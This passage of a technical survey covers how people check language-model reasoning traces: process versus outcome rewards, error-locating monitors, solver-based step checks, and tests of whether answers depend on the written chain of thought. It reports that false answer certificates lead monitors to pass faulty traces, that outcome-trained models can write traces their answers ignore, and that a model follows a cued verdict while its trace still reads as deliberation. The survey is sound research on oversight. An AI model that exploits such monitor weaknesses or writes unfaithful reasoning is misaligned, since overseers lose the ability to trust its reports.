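Uesato and colleagues tested whether it matters which kind of feedback a model learns from, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained the process-based version to imitate human-written solutions. For the outcome-based version, they gave the model five worked examples, had it generate solutions, retrained it on those with the right answer, and repeated this several times. Annotators then looked for mistakes in 200 solutions from each model, all with correct final answers.

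| Training | How they picked the final solution | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with a faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

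Outcome training nearly matched process training on final-answer accuracy, but two to three times as many of its right answers came from faulty solutions. The exact figures in the last column are uncertain. The 12.4% is an average over annotators. Counting only solutions in which both annotators found a mistake gives 2.1%, and counting those in which at least one did gives 22.8%.

The table also shows that an outcome reward model reduced the imitation-trained model's rate of faulty solutions from 11.4% to 4.4%, almost as much as the process reward model did, even though it was trained without step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that its scores agreed more closely with the step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. They caution that this may be specific to GSM8K. In grade-school arithmetic, a false step probably leads to a wrong answer most of the time, so detecting false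 steps helps a model predict which answers are wrong.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases a training method on the same idea. A verifier works through a solution, judges its steps, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It is rewarded only for that prediction. The paper argues that the verifier's judgements of steps improve as a by-product, provided that the validity of the steps determines the outcome. The 34 + 20 − 7 trace does not meet that condition. A verifier that caught both false counts and therefore predicted that the final answer was wrong would get no reward, because the answer is right.

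*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The researchers used a large process reward model instead of human annotators, and trained smaller reward models on the same solutions with either step labels or outcome labels. The models trained on step labels did significantly better, whether they trained on one solution per problem or 200. So the near-tie on GSM8K answers may not hold for harder mathematics.

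Part of that advantage exists because answer checking is weak. Lightman and colleagues labeled outcomes either by comparing final answers or by using the large reward model to judge whether the whole solution was sound. The large model's labels worked noticeably better. Comparing answers passes solutions that are right by luck, though the researchers suspect this problem is larger on MATH than elsewhere.

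### Why learned traces are hard to mark

GSM8K solutions have a line break after each step, and Uesato and colleagues capped step-by-step generation at 15 steps. But a reasoning model's trace has no agreed step boundaries, and a correctness label applies to a whole segment. If one segment contains "34 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5", the label "incorrect" doesn't show which count is wrong.

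Reasoning models also take exploratory steps that turn out to be wrong and correct them later. In the earlier example trace, the model has to undo its interim total of 53 before it can reach 47, so the annotation rule of Uesato and colleagues counts that total as a major mistake. The rule then labels every later step "incorrect", including the correct subtraction and the check on 1 to 15. Gadetsky and colleagues train only on the position of the first error because it may be unclear which steps count as correct after that. Ignoring the later steps loses little if a solution never recovers from its mistake, but in a trace that backtracks every few lines, most of the useful work may come after the first error.

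Some evidence suggests that process reward models perform poorly even on tidier traces than these. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than ordinary language models prompted to critique each step.

### Finding the first error in physics solutions

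In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how well current language models do as critics. They took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a numbered solution to every one. None of the 237 resulting traces contained artificial errors.

They needed a rule for what counts as an error when a model is exploring. Under their rule, the first error is in whichever numbered step first asserts something false, whether about the question, the science and mathematics involved, or what came earlier in the trace. A model can propose an approach, test it and drop it without making an error, but any false claim it makes while exploring counts as one, even if the model later repairs the claim or never uses it. A plausible claim with an incomplete justification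 isn't an error unless it is false.

Under this rule, giving up on the list in the counting trace is not an error, and neither is "33 + 20 = 53", which is true. "There are 53 such numbers" would be an error, even if the next line corrected it. The wording in the trace is "for a total of 53", which could be read as either the sum or the claim that there are 53 such numbers.

Physicists annotated 174 of the traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 annotated all of them and revised its verdicts in a debate with GPT-5.5. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. The two sides agreed on whether a trace contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. In the final labels, 130 traces had no errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error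 in the reasoning.

Eight other models then acted as monitors, reporting whether each trace contained an error and where the first one was. The table gives their average results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty traces flagged and the share of clean traces passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Exact location is the share of faulty traces for which a monitor named the step with the first error.

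| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy | Exact location |
|---|---|---|
| The trace one step at a time, no later steps | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| The whole trace | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| The whole trace and a reference answer described as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| The whole trace and a reference answer described as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| The same, but only after giving a verdict without the answer | 0.783 | 0.418 |

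Without the answer, the monitors' accuracy varied widely. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.844, while DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 0.525. DeepSeek's model caught 97% of the faulty traces, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 92% of the clean ones. The one-step-at-a-time condition matters for anyone who wants to stop a model partway through a task, but its results aren't directly comparable because a monitor that decides separately at every step has more chances to raise a false alarm.

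Monitors seem to improve from mediocre to fairly good when given the correct answer, though a program could score 0.888 on these traces without reading any reasoning, by flagging every trace whose answer differed from the reference. To see how much of the improvement came from this shortcut, Yeadon and colleagues separated the faulty traces by whether their answers were wrong. When monitors had the correct answer, the share flagged rose by 0.299 for traces with wrong answers. For the 24 traces with right answers, it changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). There was no evidence that having the answer helped monitors find the false steps in these 24 traces, even though their instructions warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

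### Giving monitors a false answer

Traces with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues also tested seven of the monitors by keeping each trace fixed and changing only which answer was described as correct. They call that description a certificate.

For 82 traces with wrong answers, the researchers gave monitors a false certificate that presented the trace's answer as correct. The share of traces flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with a true certificate and 38.9 points lower than with no reference answer, so the drop was not due only to losing the correct answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the first error exactly without a reference answer. Monitors passed the trace in 2 of these cases when given a true certificate and in 98 when given a false one that matched the trace's answer.

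For 50 clean traces, they certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and flagging rose by 0.580. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors claimed the error was in a step inside the argument rather than in the conclusion, even though the reasoning was labeled as having no errors.

Even good monitors missed most of the faulty traces when the certificate matched the wrong conclusion. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty traces without an answer but only 19% with the matching certificate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%. Yeadon and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily irrational, since a reliable answer key is evidence about whether a solution has gone wrong. But a test score then combines checking the argument with checking the answer, and a monitor could check only the argument on a task with no known answer. False certificates can also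 occur unintentionally, since 16 of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective.

The result about right answers with hidden errors is much less secure than the result of the certificate experiment. It rests on 24 traces, and the lead author made the final decision on 16 of their labels. Most of the errors were also harmless. Eight were in exploratory branches or repaired before the end, seven were side claims, and seven were slips that happened not to affect the result. In one of these slips, a model used the wrong formula twice, and the errors cancelled because the unwanted factor squared to one.

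Only two traces reached the right answer through an argument with a substantive failure. In one, the question asked, among other things, which way a violin's resonance frequency moves when a player adds a mute to the bridge. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down". The frequency also falls, so the answer was right, but the argument was about the wrong quantity. Two cases are too few to show how often monitors miss this kind of failure.

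The solutions were also easier to check than a reasoning model's raw chain of thought. The models were prompted to write numbered steps with one logical operation in each, so the monitors didn't have to find the steps. The solutions were also written for a reader, with no attempt to hide anything. The monitors located the first error in about a quarter of these solutions and would probably do worse on raw chains of thought.

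### Translating steps for a logic solver

One way to avoid being swayed by the answer is to replace the reader's judgement with a calculation. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a learned check, in which a model predicts whether a step is right, from a programmatic check, in which software tests the step against a stated rule. A learned check can be gamed, and its results are hard to inspect. A programmatic check needs no step labels, but someone has to put the step into a form that software can test.

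*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each reasoning step in logic problems written in ordinary language. The reasoning model must write each step in three parts: the context (facts from the problem and earlier conclusions), an explanation (background assumptions, such as that a father is a parent) and a new conclusion. Another language model translates these into a formal language. The Z3 solver then tests whether the conclusion follows by adding its negation to the premises and looking for a contradiction.

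For instance, a step in the counting problem might use "every multiple of 15 is a multiple of 3" and "30 is a multiple of 15" to conclude that 30 is a multiple of 3. The solver would add "30 is not a multiple of 3". The three statements can't all be true, so the conclusion follows.

A step gets full marks for logic if its conclusion follows from its premises, none if the premises imply the opposite, and partial credit if the solver can't decide. A language model also judges whether the premises come from the problem and whether the background assumptions are acceptable. If the combined score is too low, the reasoning model gets an explanation of what failed and rewrites the step.

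Hu and colleagues tried this with seven models on eight benchmarks. For GPT-4o-mini, the average share of steps that failed verification fell from 37% to 19%, and the share of problems with a right answer and every step verified rose from 22% to 47%. Accuracy on final answers rose from 71% to 78%. The accuracy gain is stronger evidence than the step results, because the solver that chose the steps also graded them. Other models gained less. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy barely changed, and its share of unverified steps rose on three of the eight benchmarks.

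As with *Logic-LM*, the weak point is the translation. GPT-4o-mini both translated the steps and judged the premises, and it was instructed to be lenient in the consistency check and flag only direct conflicts. If the premises "there are 34 multiples of 3" and "there are 7 multiples of 15" were wrong but got through, the solver would still correctly confirm that 34 + 20 − 7 = 47. An unverified step might be false, badly translated or simply too hard for the solver. If a step still scores too low after two attempts to regenerate it, the system accepts the best version it has and moves on, so a finished trace can contain steps that never passed.

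### Training on planted errors

A symbolic system can also produce better training data for a process reward model. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a chain of logical steps that a prover has confirmed. They corrupt one step, for instance by changing its conclusion or applying a rule backwards, and recompute the later steps as if it were true. For most kinds of error, the prover confirms that the bad conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. A language model then turns the correct and corrupted chains into prose, producing a pair of traces that are identical up to a known first error.

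For the counting problem, such a pair might be 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 and 34 + 20 − 6 = 48. The wrong count carries through to the final answer. A process reward model trained only on pairs like this gets no examples of a second mistake cancelling the first, or of a model going back to correct its own error. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates limit the variety of errors, and that the method suits problems with an explicit logical form.

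The training did help on logic problems. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B when the trained process reward model, rather than the untrained model, chose among eight attempts. Little of this improvement carried over to mathematics. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions with the first error marked, the Llama model's score rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100.

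Chi and Wang also used 100 of their synthetic traces to test well-known models. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of traces. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. They conclude that finding the first error takes more than ordinary step classification, but the need to classify several steps correctly in a row could explain much of the gap. If the first error is at step four, a checker has to be right about all four steps, and one that is right 86.6% of the time would manage that in about 56% of traces if its mistakes were independent. Either way, a supervisor who is fairly accurate on single steps will often fail to find the first error in a long trace.

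### Process reward models without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues use no human labels, provers or answer keys. They use an existing language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to score how plausible each possible position of the first error is. To score the third step as the first error, for example, they write a plus sign after steps one and two and a minus sign after step three, then add up the log probabilities the model assigns to those signs. They do this for about 13 traces at once, so that earlier traces serve as examples for later ones. They then train a process reward model to choose the positions that score best.

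The joint score could be very high when every trace got the same verdict, either that the first step was wrong or that there was no error, so the researchers added a penalty for batches dominated by these two verdicts. The model trained with this penalty beat the original model's separate judgements on all four parts of ProcessBench. It still found the exact first error in only 44% of faulty solutions to grade-school problems and 34% of those to olympiad-level problems.

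It did much better at choosing among eight solutions. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, it chose correctly 60.1% of the time. Nine process reward models trained with step or answer labels scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, and a perfect selector would have scored 69.1%. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a process reward model can be useful without locating errors perfectly. A supervisor should therefore treat a checker's success at picking answers as weak evidence that it can find the faulty step.

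The method also relies on the model's judgement, though not on a human's. If Qwen accepts "34 multiples of 3", nothing in the training data will correct it. The solver and the planted errors provide a check from outside the model, at least for steps that someone can put into symbols.

### Does outcome training make steps more correct?

A supervisor would have less to check if training on final answers also made the steps more reliable. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they measure different things.

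The dispute began with the metric Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of K attempts has the right answer. RLVR improves results for a single attempt, but several studies found that the base model catches up when K is large enough. One explanation is that training adds no new reasoning and only makes existing good attempts more frequent. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suspected instead that many of the base model's successes were lucky. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the final answer is correct and the chain of thought is "logically accurate and complete", which rules out the attempt with 34 + 20 − 7 that Pass@K would accept.

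They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the chains of thought and checked the judge's reliability by hand. The trained model did better on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The improvement began early in training and extended to new questions.

Wen and colleagues offer a proof that this should happen. Let α be the probability that a correct chain leads to a right answer, β the same probability for an incorrect chain, and p the share of chains that are correct. With a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantage is

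- for correct chains: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ
- for incorrect chains: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training favours correct chains on average. For example, with α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and p = 0.5, σ is about 0.49 and the averages are +0.61 and −0.61.

These are averages over each class of chain. In the same example, any attempt with a right answer gets (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.49, or about +0.82, whether its chain is correct or not. So among the incorrect chains, training favours those that reach the right answer, which would tend to raise β and weaken the pressure the proof relies on. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The theorem also assumes that α > β, which is reasonable for long derivations but much less so for yes-or-no questions, where bad reasoning reaches the right answer half the time.

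Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report contrary results. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with different rewards. The process reward was the share of steps that matched the reference calculations. They used GPT-4o to help with the error analysis, and they rated whether the traces for 45 of the questions were logically well-formed.

| Reward | Right answers, full test set (%) | Valid traces, 45 questions (%) |
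|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33 | 56 |
| Final answer only | 54 | 40 |
| Steps only | 64 | 22 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61 | 60 |

After outcome training, accuracy rose but the share of valid traces fell from 56% to 40%. That drop amounts to about seven traces and could be chance. The researchers also describe their base model as answering directly without a chain of thought, so its traces may not be comparable. Validity fell more in the model rewarded only for steps, which wrote long traces that often contradicted themselves, even though it earned credit for each local match with the reference. According to the paper's summary, step rewards lead to more valid traces, but these figures support that only when step rewards are mixed with a small outcome reward.

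Both sides could be right about what they measured. For a single attempt, CoT-Pass@K is the share of all attempts that have both a right answer and a correct chain, so it rises when a model simply gets more answers right. Suppose a base model gets 30 answers right in 100 attempts, 24 of them with correct chains, and after training it gets 80 right, 56 of them with correct chains. Its score more than doubles, from 24% to 56%, but the share of right answers with a faulty chain also rises, from 20% to 30%.

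A supervisor who has confirmed the answer, or who can't confirm it but is inclined to believe it, needs to know that last figure. Uesato and colleagues measured the same quantity on GSM8K, where training on final answers left 12.4% of right answers with a faulty step even after an outcome reward model had picked the solutions. The 24 hidden errors that Yeadon and colleagues found among 154 right answers come to 16%, from far stronger models on far harder questions and with a stricter definition of error. The two rates can't show whether training has made reasoning better or worse, but both are too high for a supervisor to assume that the steps are correct because the answer is.

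## Checking whether the answer depends on the written steps

A reasoning trace can be entirely correct and still have no influence on the answer. Reading the trace isn't enough to detect this, so researchers alter it and check whether the answer changes.

### Cutting, altering and resampling

An experimenter could interfere with the counting trace in these ways:

- Truncate it after "a total of 53" and make the model answer at once. If it answers 47, it didn't need the remaining lines.
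- Alter a line and let the model carry on, as in the earlier example of changing "six" multiples of 15 to "seven".
- Resample it by deleting everything from "Wait" onwards and letting the model write a new ending, many times over. If half of the new endings stop at 53, a lot depended on that "Wait".

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, used the first two methods in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. The last two columns below give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the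 positions of the cut or mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Accuracy with a trace (%) | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace had little effect on the model's answers to the school science questions, but the model often needed it for algebra. The accuracy gain is a poor guide to how much the answers depend on the trace, since the traces for LogiQA changed many answers but barely improved the score.

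Lanham and colleagues added two tests to rule out other explanations for why a trace helps. Replacing the trace with a string of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit didn't come merely from extra computing time. Accuracy stayed about the same when another model paraphrased the trace, so the benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in the choice of words. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) still uses all four tests, to compare languages that have more data available with those that have less. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the truncation and mistake tests when comparing subquestion formats.

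Model size also affects how much the answer depends on the trace. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On sums, traces mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. The simplest explanation is that a model needs a trace less when it can answer without one. So a supervisor who finds that answers depend on the trace for one type of task can't assume the same of the next model, which may find the task easy.

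### Finding the sentences that matter

Most sentences in a reasoning model's trace probably don't matter individually. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the ones that do. They used a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

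They first tried the older method of stopping the model after each sentence, forcing an answer 100 times, and measuring how much the sentence had shifted the distribution of answers. By this measure, calculations were the most important sentences. But a calculation may follow inevitably from an earlier decision to do it, and forcing an answer right after that decision won't reveal the decision's importance, because the model doesn't have the result yet.

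Their alternative, counterfactual importance, uses resampling:

1. Keep everything before a sentence, and let the model write 100 new continuations from that point.
2. Discard the continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning, as judged by a model that converts sentences to lists of numbers and compares them.
3. Compare the final answers of the rest with those of 100 continuations that keep the original sentence.

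By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered most, and calculations mattered less. In the counting trace, "I'll count multiples instead" would probably matter more than "There are 33 multiples of 3", because almost any continuation that follows the plan will reach 33.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, so the model starts towards an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct answer declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal. It gets 419,430, works out that this takes 19 binary digits, notices the conflict with 20, rechecks its arithmetic, and eventually explains the missing zero. Forcing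 an answer does not detect the importance of sentence 13 at all.

To see which sentences affected each other, Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model from attending to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. This method identified the links between the first doubt about 20, the discovery of the conflict and its resolution. Unlike the graphs drawn from text, it tests each link causally, although its results agreed only modestly with those from resampling (average correlation 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together).

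Resampling takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average trace would need about 14,400 continuations, so the method can be used to study a few traces closely but not to check everything a model writes.

### What a fall in accuracy can mean

Cutting off a model's reasoning partway, or inserting a false line the model would never have written, creates a situation that doesn't occur in normal use. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% when an experimenter deletes a passage, the model may have needed the reasoning in that passage. But the deletion also leaves text unlike what the model saw in training, and that alone could lower accuracy.

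In the experiment by Lanham and colleagues, accuracy on two question sets dropped slightly as the string of dots got longer. A long string of dots contains no less reasoning than a short one, so lost reasoning can't explain the drop. The researchers suggest that the model hadn't encountered such sequences in training. Similarly, if accuracy falls after someone removes the illegible passages from a trace, the cause may be that the edited trace is unfamiliar to the model, not that it lost reasoning the model needed.

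An unchanged answer is easier to interpret after truncating the written steps than after altering them. With truncation, the model reached the answer without the missing text, however unusual the situation this put it in. When an alteration introduces a mistake, the answer may stay the same because the model corrected the mistake.

Resampling avoids much of this trouble because the model writes all the replacement text itself. But the model may restate a removed idea, which *Thought Branches* (2025) calls resilience. If an experimenter removes "15 and 30 are in both lists", the model may state the overlap two lines later and still answer 47. The sentence would look unimportant even though the answer depends on its idea. *Thought Branches* therefore also measures importance with the idea absent from the entire trace, removing it again whenever it reappears.

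### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues defined one score to test whether RLVR makes models depend on what they write, and another to test whether it makes the writing more useful to someone else.

Causal importance starts from truncation. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer when forced to answer after the first k tokens of a trace, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

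causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, giving that answer or not. For probabilities a and b,

JS(a, b) = H((a + b)/2) − (H(a) + H(b))/2

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for certainty of opposite outcomes.

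The table works this out for two imaginary models writing the same counting trace, with five cuts instead of one at every token.

| Trace up to | Model A: probability of 47 | JS | Model B: probability of 47 | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 multiples of 3 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| 20 multiples of 5 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| total of 53 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0 |
| six multiples of 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0 |
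| 53 − 6 = 47 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Mean (causal importance) | | 0.40 | | 0.003 |

Model A needed the counting to reach its answer, while Model B could already give its answer after one line, and possibly before. The score is an average over the trace, so it also depends on where the decisive step falls. A model that reaches its answer in the first line and uses the next nine to check it would score low, even if the answer depended entirely on that first line.

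For sufficiency, the researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace, then ask another model, the verifier, to follow the reasoning and report the answer it leads to. The verifier does this once with the question and once without, and the trace scores 1 if the two replies match and 0 if they don't. The counting trace should score 1, since it still ends in "53 − 6". If the trace contained only "count the multiples of each number and correct for the overlap", the verifier could work out 47 when given the question, but without the question it would have to reply that it found no answer, so the trace would score 0. If seven out of ten traces score 1, sufficiency is 0.7.

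Yu and colleagues point out that the test is lenient, because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. The test also doesn't check whether the steps are true, so the trace with two false counts, 34 + 20 − 7, would pass easily.

### What outcome training did on 40 puzzles

In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba that could follow instructions but had no training in long reasoning. They trained it on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checkable puzzles such as small sudokus, matrix manipulation and geometry. Each task had 20,000 training examples and a limit of 1,024 tokens for reasoning.

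Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had causal importance below 0.1. The scores improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks with smaller gains, sufficiency usually fell.

Tasks on which the model wrote useful traces before training also tended to have useful traces afterwards (the correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency). This fits with training on an outcome reward, because if the model can find the answer without using its trace, a better trace doesn't increase the reward.

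Accuracy on matrix manipulation, for instance, rose while the traces shrank to a restatement of the instructions, with none of the intermediate matrices. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, a trained Llama model's whole trace was "reasoning process here", copied from the placeholder in its prompt.

Low causal importance could be an artifact of truncation, so the researchers also trained models to answer these tasks directly, without a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models with traces were on average about 5 points less accurate than the models without. On tasks where at least one score was high, the models with traces were 18 points more accurate. This is better evidence than truncation alone, because answering directly is familiar to a model trained to do it. The comparison shows that a model can learn the task without a trace. It doesn't prove that the model with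 a trace ignored it, but the two results together make that the likely explanation.

Results for other models were mixed. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on most tasks, and the Llama model also had many low scores. Qwen2.5-7B wrote more sufficient traces after training, though its answers to some tasks still hardly depended on them. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Both scores rose with an accuracy gain below 50 points, so the 50-point line describes the puzzles and isn't a general threshold.

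The example trace for MATH shows how much these scores leave out. The problem asks for the area between two V-shaped graphs, and the trained model correctly answers 4.5. But the region is a square standing on one corner, and the model calculates the area of a nonexistent triangle with base 6 and height 1.5, which happens to be the same. A reader could follow the trace to the right answer even if the model hadn't understood the shape.

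### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of raising the scores. In the first, they picked eight tasks with both scores near zero and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained the small model to imitate these explanations without the final answers, then ran RLVR as before.

| Example traces | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
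|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

A few examples made a large difference. With more of them, accuracy also ended between about 50% and 63%, compared with 30% for RLVR alone. So useful reasoning could improve accuracy on these tasks, but the original model apparently wrote it too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

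The other remedy needs no expert examples. It adds one of the scores to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + α × sufficiency, or outcome reward + β × causal importance

Setting α or β to 1 raised the corresponding score and generally the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, since a verifier would then have the question either way. To check for this, the researchers removed any paraphrase of the question from the traces and rescored them. Sufficiency still rose, which suggests that most of the improvement didn't depend on copying.

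Neither reward makes the steps correct. In one example, a model rewarded for causal importance has to count the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. It writes out a binary number containing eight ones and reports 16, but the right count is 17. In another, a model rewarded for sufficiency concludes that a string needs −1 swaps "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". These traces are more specific than the earlier "reasoning process here", so a checker can find errors in them, but a supervisor would still need to check each step.

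All these models have at most seven billion parameters, and their longest traces are a fraction of the length a frontier model writes on a hard problem. The counts of 19 and 17 tasks are therefore weak evidence about frontier models. An outcome reward makes a model depend on its trace when it can't get the answer otherwise, and this condition seems more likely than the counts to apply to frontier models. A frontier model can do more without a trace, so its answers might not depend on the trace for more of its routine work, though they presumably would for a long proof or a week of programming. Yu and colleagues didn't test this. A developer could start by comparing accuracy with and without reasoning on the tasks that matter. Outsiders have fewer options, because measuring causal importance requires the raw trace and the probabilities of answers, and a developer may release neither.

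### Can a reader spot the steps that matter?

If important steps looked important, a supervisor could find them by reading and save the cost of resampling. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this. They measure a step's importance by its advantage. An earlier section used that word for how a whole trace scored against its group. Here it applies to a single step:

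advantage of a step = chance of reaching the answer after the step − chance before it

Monte Carlo sampling estimates the chance of reaching the answer from each point in the trace. The model finishes the trace many times from that point (50 in the experiments), and the estimate is the fraction of those completions that reach the answer. The answer used was usually the one the model originally gave, whether right or wrong.

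In one trace, the model expresses ordinary doubt twice. It first writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which has no effect on its chance of reaching its answer. Later it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovers a sign error and raises the chance from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 points. Such steps are rare, making up 1.8% of those Qwen3-1.7B wrote in the main test with its long reasoning mode off. The researchers asked larger language models to identify consequential steps from the text, and also trained models, which they call critics, to do so.

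The untrained models did poorly. The critics did much better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55–60% of the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest were consequential, close to the limit of 61–62% that sampling noise would set even for a perfect reader. For traces with a right answer, the figure was 8–16% against a limit of 72%. Larger critics weren't much better. Part of the gap between wrong and right answers may be an artefact, because models often produce a wrong answer abruptly in the last line, and a critic can learn to flag last lines. But a supervisor would most like to know which step led to the answer when the answer is right.

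However, a step can be logically necessary and have no advantage, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always gets the counting question right but has to count to do so, its chance of reaching 47 is close to 100% before it writes a word, so every step has an advantage near zero. Changing a count would still change the answer. For this model, the tests would give the following results on the line "six multiples of 15".

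| Test | Result for "six multiples of 15" |
|---|---|
| Force an answer before and after the line | Large change, because the model now has the last number it needs |
| Change "six" to "seven" | Answer changes to 46, unless the model corrects it |
| Advantage from resampling | About zero, because the model would have counted six anyway |

This affects another of their findings. They classified the traces by how the chance of a correct answer changed over the response, and found that it was above one half throughout in 24% of responses with the reasoning mode off and 61% with it on. They interpret this as the problem being effectively solved before the response begins. But the chance at the start is the chance of reaching the correct answer after writing more reasoning, so it shows that the model will reliably find the answer, not that it already has it.

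Advantage is more informative for hard problems, where the outcome is uncertain, and it can show when a prompt has already settled the outcome. When Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B for moral judgements of real-life anecdotes, 58% of responses contained a consequential step. When they added a cue suggesting a verdict, the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. Only 15% of responses with the cue contained a consequential step, though the traces still read as deliberation.

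### The dispute over faithfulness

Researchers disagree about how much all this should lower trust in a trace. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), estimate that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model, and argue that this is a mistake.

Their standard is demanding. A faithful trace has to be sound, meaning that its steps follow proper reasoning. It has to be causally relevant, so that reversing a step would change the conclusion. And it has to be complete, disclosing everything relevant that influenced the answer. (The soundness requirement is a difference from the definition used so far, under which a trace can faithfully report bad reasoning.) They then collect evidence that traces fall short:

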